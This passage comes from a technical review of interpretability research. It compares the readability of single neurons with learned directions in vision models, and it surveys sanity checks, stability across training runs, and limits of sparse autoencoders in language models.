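| ResNet-50 | yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The directions scored higher in every comparison, and every difference was statistically significant. Matching the categories nearly doubled the gap for ResNet-50, from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the flaw had not created the advantage. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials by hand and concluded that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

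The directions came from images chosen by how they activated the neuron. The experiment therefore shows that NMF can extract a clearer pattern from a neuron's responses, but it does not test directions found for a whole layer. Colin and colleagues leave that to future research.

They also report that the advantage of directions grows with depth. Scores for directions correlated significantly with depth, at 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the fact that only the correlations for directions were significant does not prove that they differ from those for neurons. By a standard approximate test with about 80 units per group, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 is well within chance, and the gap between 0.35 and 0.09 is just short of significant. The trend is plausible, since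 later layers have to represent more complex things, but these data support it only weakly.

### How far directions lie from neurons

Colin and colleagues measured how close each direction was to a single neuron with an axis-alignment score. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, it is

$$\mathcal H(d)=\frac{\sqrt p-\|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt p-1},$$

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs, and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the direction. They averaged the score over all directions in a model.

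A one-hot vector has a single weight of 1, so its sum and length are both 1, and its score is (√p − 1)/(√p − 1) = 1. A direction that weights all p neurons equally at 1/√p also has length 1, but its weights sum to √p, so its score is 0. For a direction spread evenly over m neurons, the ratio of sum to length is √m. In a layer of 100 neurons, a direction spread evenly over four has a score of (10 − 2)/9, or about 0.89, and one spread evenly over 25 has a score of about 0.56.

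ResNet-50 scored 0.40 on average and VGG16 scored 0.45, a small but highly significant difference. In a wide layer of p neurons, a direction spread evenly over m of them scores close to 1 − √(m/p), so these averages match directions spread evenly over about 36% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 30% in VGG16. Real directions have uneven weights, but in both networks the typical one is far from any single neuron.

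This difference could explain why the ranking of the two models depends on the unit. With neurons, people scored 76.2% on ResNet-50 and 77.1% on VGG16, not a significant difference. With directions, they scored 85.1% on ResNet-50 and 81.5% on VGG16. If ResNet-50 spreads its features over more neurons, each neuron's images are more mixed, which lowers its score no matter how clear the underlying features are. A score for single neurons therefore depends on both how readable a network's features are and how closely they line up with neurons. The comparison of 835 vision models by Zimmermann and colleagues, which ranked VGG16 above ResNet-50, used only neurons, so it cannot separate the two.

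Colin and colleagues first interpreted the lower alignment as greater superposition in ResNet-50. In the abstract of the published version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), they more cautiously describe the features as more distributed and "potentially more superposed". The caution is right, because redundant copies like those Doimo and colleagues found would also lower the score.

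### Directions and width

All three comparisons support half of the 2019 result, that combinations of neurons can be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. They used ordinary networks and real images, so the image-synthesis search cannot explain the difference. Two also used human participants instead of relying on the researchers' own judgement. But the gap was much smaller than in 2019. People answered correctly in more than three quarters of the trials with neurons from ResNet-50 and VGG16, whereas Gilboa and Gur-Ari found images for typical neurons in wide layers uninterpretable.

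None of the studies trained the same network at several widths, so none tests whether neurons become harder to read as a layer widens. Klindt and colleagues varied the number of k-means directions and kept the 256 neurons fixed. Dey and colleagues compared layers within one AlexNet. Two of the three layers with the largest differences were the widest, but the third was one of the narrowest. ResNet-50 has wider convolutional layers than VGG16 and less aligned directions, as the dilution explanation predicts, but the two networks also differ in depth and in how their layers connect.

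Repeating the measurements at several widths would distinguish the two explanations. If wider layers spread each feature over more neurons, then as width increases, scores for neurons and axis alignment should fall while scores for directions stay level. If neurons are mixed only because a layer has too few of them for its features, scores for neurons should rise towards those for directions, and the learned directions should move closer to the neuron axes.

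## Whether the directions found belong to the network

The user studies show that people find directions easier to interpret than neurons, but they do not show that the network uses those directions. A direction could look meaningful because similar images produce similar activations in almost any network, or because the method that found it favours readable results. Evidence for both explanations has accumulated since 2023. Researchers have also found that the directions change from one run of the method to the next, and that some variables need more than one direction.

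### Readable directions without training

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any interpretable direction in it must come from the data, the architecture or the method. Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison of neurons and k-means directions on an untrained copy of their image classifier, and the directions were already easier to interpret than the neurons. An image's colour was a good guide to whether it would excite a given neuron or direction before training, but its label was a better guide afterwards.

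This seems to contradict the untrained atlas of 2019, in which Gilboa and Gur-Ari found no clusters and no interpretable images, but the two controls measured different things. K-means always divides the images into groups, even when the activations have no natural clusters, whereas a UMAP plot can show that there are none. Klindt and colleagues also looked at real photographs, which always show something recognisable. The atlas had to produce its pictures by a search through the network's random weights, which do nothing to steer the search towards natural shapes. One study also used an early block and the other the last hidden layer. The two agree on colour, because images of similar colour also ended up near each other in the untrained atlas.

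Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each model and of several randomised copies. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other passages also activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result on single-layer models.

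Another control by Heap and colleagues suggests where the readable features of a random network come from. They replaced each word's input vector in a trained model with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, by contrast, the word "whale" always enters as the same vector. Random layers transform that vector but usually keep it distinguishable from others, so an SAE can find a direction for it, and "the word whale" is an easy description to confirm.

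They then measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in deeper layers responded to more words, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, features in all layers responded to only one or a few words. So training does add something, as it did in the image classifier, but the difference may not show in an average readability score. A direction's readability is poor evidence that the network learned it unless an untrained copy lacks similar directions.

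### Dictionaries with random parts

If the directions in an SAE reflect what a network has learned, replacing them with random ones should ruin the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with three deliberately handicapped versions of an SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active.
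- The frozen encoder has random detecting weights, so chance largely determines what excites each feature. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Concept detection is the accuracy of the single best feature at recognising a property such as the language of a text, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing the features changes one fact in the model's output without changing others.

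| Version | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE, then predict from each description which passages would activate the feature. The accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

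Random features can easily pass concept detection by luck, because among tens of thousands of them a few will happen to correlate with any given concept, and the test picks the best one. The soft-frozen result needs a different explanation. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions stay too close to their random starting points to match real features, because the chance that a given direction lies within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting points is practically zero.

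That argument is weaker than it looks. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's directions can therefore align substantially with real features, so it is better described as partly trained than random. The frozen decoder is the actual test of random directions, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

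Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. They also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an image model, by looking at the images that excited their features. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer than the random ones, while many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

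The correct features of real activations are unknown, so the researchers also built artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. An SAE with 3,200 features could in principle recover them all. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

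By the compressed-sensing formula, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes at least about 20 × ln(160), or 101 dimensions, so this problem was near the limit of what is solvable. TopK's success shows that it could be solved. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real networks, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. An SAE can therefore rebuild most of a layer's activations from directions that are not the ones that generated them.

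### Directions that change between runs

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations shows how much the result depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing of features, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

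In Pythia 160M, SAEs from different runs, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so interpretability evidently doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in another run responded to fragments inside longer, often foreign, words.

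Longer training raised the overlap, but using more features, or allowing more to be active at once, lowered it. Older designs that penalise feature activations were more stable than TopK, which did best on the artificial data.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger SAE simply adds features that a smaller one lacks. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so part of a small SAE's error comes from missing features. Features that resembled existing ones tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

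Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, and the colour directions are at right angles to the shape directions. A small SAE can use six features and represent a blue square with two of them, each with an activation of 1. A large SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own direction. The vector for a blue square has length √2, so a single feature with an activation of √2 (about 1.41) reproduces it exactly. This lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ, so training favours a "blue square" feature even though the network represents blue and square separately.

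Leask and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend partly on its dictionary size, the number of features it can learn. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, since larger dictionaries do not converge on a single correct list of features.

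### When there is a unique answer

Whether an activation vector corresponds to a unique list of active features depends on the features' directions and on how many can be active together. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If at most one is active, the activation vector always determines which one. If two can be active, the vector (1, 1) could come from the third feature alone or from the first two together, and no method can distinguish these cases from the activations.

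In general, every combination of up to k active features must produce a different activation vector. This holds when no set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel out. In the example, three directions cancel, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0, so the requirement is met for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) connects this rule to training. Its theorem, like that of Reizinger and colleagues, assumes that underlying variables generate the images and that training reaches the best possible solution, but it allows the numbers of variables and neurons to differ. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are independent combinations of variables that affect the classes, the part of its activations that the classifier uses is a linear function of the variables. If the variables are also sparse and satisfy the rule, each can be recovered. With too few neurons,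 the best solution is generally not linear, and a search for directions is not guaranteed to recover the variables.

In the 2019 networks, the probabilities of the ten classes could depend on at most nine independent combinations of the activations, because only the differences between class scores affect the probabilities. By this standard, even the narrow networks, with 20 and 64 neurons, had enough neurons. The theorem does not cover the parts of the activations that the classifier does not use.

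Zhou and Klindt also prove that single neurons should line up with single variables when the layer has exactly as many neurons as variables, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. The proof does not cover layers with more neurons than variables, so it gives no reason to expect readable neurons in a wide layer. Even when the theorems apply, they show only that a unique answer exists. An SAE may still fail to find it, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data.

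### Unstable features in a stable region

A feature that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random initialisation, and estimated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

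The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures. The pairing method probably isn't the reason, since both teams tried an alternative and got nearly the same matches. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, and compared only the decoder directions.

They then deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable features hurt both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than deleting unstable ones, even when they deleted four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable features.

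As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the layer in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region differently. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so sharing it is much weaker agreement than finding the same directions. Their masking results are a better reply to Paulo and Belrose, because they show that chance mostly affects the features that matter least.

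In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. The most dominant features were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of each other. An average that counts all features equally hides this. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands carried 7.8% of the activation for each input, and in some SAEs they carried more than 30%.

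Testing on random text can also miss mixed features. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one word in 10,000. A random sample of 100 words has about a 1% chance of containing either, so the test would almost never check the description on text that activates the feature.

These results are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features had better descriptions than unstable ones, because thousands of features can be stable while the few dozen most dominant ones are hard to interpret.

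### Variables that need more than one direction

All the methods so far treat a feature as a direction, with a larger amount meaning more of the feature. A shift that wraps round, like the one behind the rings in the 2019 atlas, does not fit this description. If the shift is an angle θ, so that 0 and 360 degrees are the same position, a layer might represent it as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The response along the first axis is then cos θ, which is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees. The response along any other single direction is also the same for some pairs of positions, so it takes two directions to determine the shift.

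An SAE with one active feature per input can only approximate the circle with separate spokes. The average squared error is about 18% of the vector's squared length with four evenly spaced features, 5% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. A larger dictionary cuts the circle into finer pieces, and each piece would look readable on its own, for instance as "digit shifted slightly to the left". Turning all the spokes by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so different training runs can produce different sets of spokes. These sets would still be fairly similar on a circle, but they could differ much more in a curved region with more dimensions.

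*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote sentences that varied mainly in one quantity, such as day of the week, year, temperature or colour, and the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. They then trained five SAE designs on the same layer and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The SAEs used many more features than a curve had dimensions, and each feature covered a stretch of the curve and partly overlapped with others. Ideally, a few features would span the whole curve and be active together all along it. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

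To put the pieces back together, the researchers looked at which features tended to be active together and which excluded each other. This grouped the features for temperature, colour and political bias correctly, and revealed a curve for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions failed, since neighbouring pieces of a curve can point in very different directions. The researchers regard grouping by activity as a workaround, because features that belong to several curves make the signal less clear.

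An earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), proposed regions of input space instead of directions as the basic unit. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so two neurons divide the input space into up to four regions, and a whole network divides it into an enormous number. Within each region, called a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

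The same direction can mean different things in different regions of activation space. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is the response along some direction. At s = 0.8 the neuron outputs 0. Doubling the activation vector raises s to 1.6 and the output to 0.6, although the direction has not changed. Black and colleagues saw this in InceptionV1, where scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's classification to "cheetah".

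If regions are the real units, inputs with different meanings should have more boundaries between them than inputs with similar meanings. For pairs of photographs, the researchers counted the neurons in later layers that switched on or off between the two activation vectors, and divided that count by the distance between the vectors. Pairs from the same class had slightly fewer boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from different classes. The difference was small but significant, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network.

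They also predicted that the network's answer would change where boundaries were dense, but it often changed far from the origin, where there were few. Most of the NMF directions they examined kept a consistent meaning across regions, which favours the ordinary view. They were unsure whether the extra accuracy justified the added complexity, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

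Atlas cells and k-means groups already lie between the two views, since both turn a region into a direction by averaging.

### Changing the activations

A readable image shows what raises the response along a direction, but the rest of the network may ignore that response. Ablation tests this by removing the direction. If v has length 1, the new activation vector is h − (h · v)v. When a classifier with weights w reads the layer, its score changes by

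$$-(h\cdot v)(w\cdot v).$$

If the response h · v is 6 and the classifier's weights for a class have a component of 0.5 along v, removing v lowers that class's score by 3. If v is at right angles to the weights of every class, removing it changes none of the scores, even if the image for v is clear. In the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2019, the signal for which way a horse faces may well lie along a direction that has no effect on the scores.

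Ablation also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which images cannot do. Heap and colleagues point out that a randomised language model predicts text very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on an SAE's reconstruction of them. Its features can be readable, but the model has no useful behaviour for them to support.

An effect on behaviour does not prove that a direction belongs to the network, either. In their causal editing test, Korznikov and colleagues take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the SAE features for Paris with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. In one layer of Gemma, random directions scored 0.554 and the trained SAE scored 0.720, but in a later layer the scores were 0.493 and 0.512.

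Part of the explanation is that directions overlap. If the network reads a signal along u, and v has a cosine of 0.3 with u, adding 10 units of v adds 3 units of the signal. The test also selects a set of features to swap, so it can assemble an effective edit from many directions that work poorly on their own. The effects of ablating or steering along v therefore need to be compared with those of random directions, just as a readability score needs to be compared with that of an untrained network.

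Variables whose values lie along a curve add a further difficulty. If the seven days of the week lay evenly on a circle of radius 1, Wednesday and Thursday would be about 51 degrees apart. Adding five units of Thursday's direction to Wednesday's vector would bring it within 8 degrees of Thursday, but make it 5.7 times as long as any real activation. As the cougar example shows, the network may treat a vector of that length differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that this is why steering with single features often works badly. In its experiments, moving the activations in steps between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's word probabilities smoothly from one value to the other.
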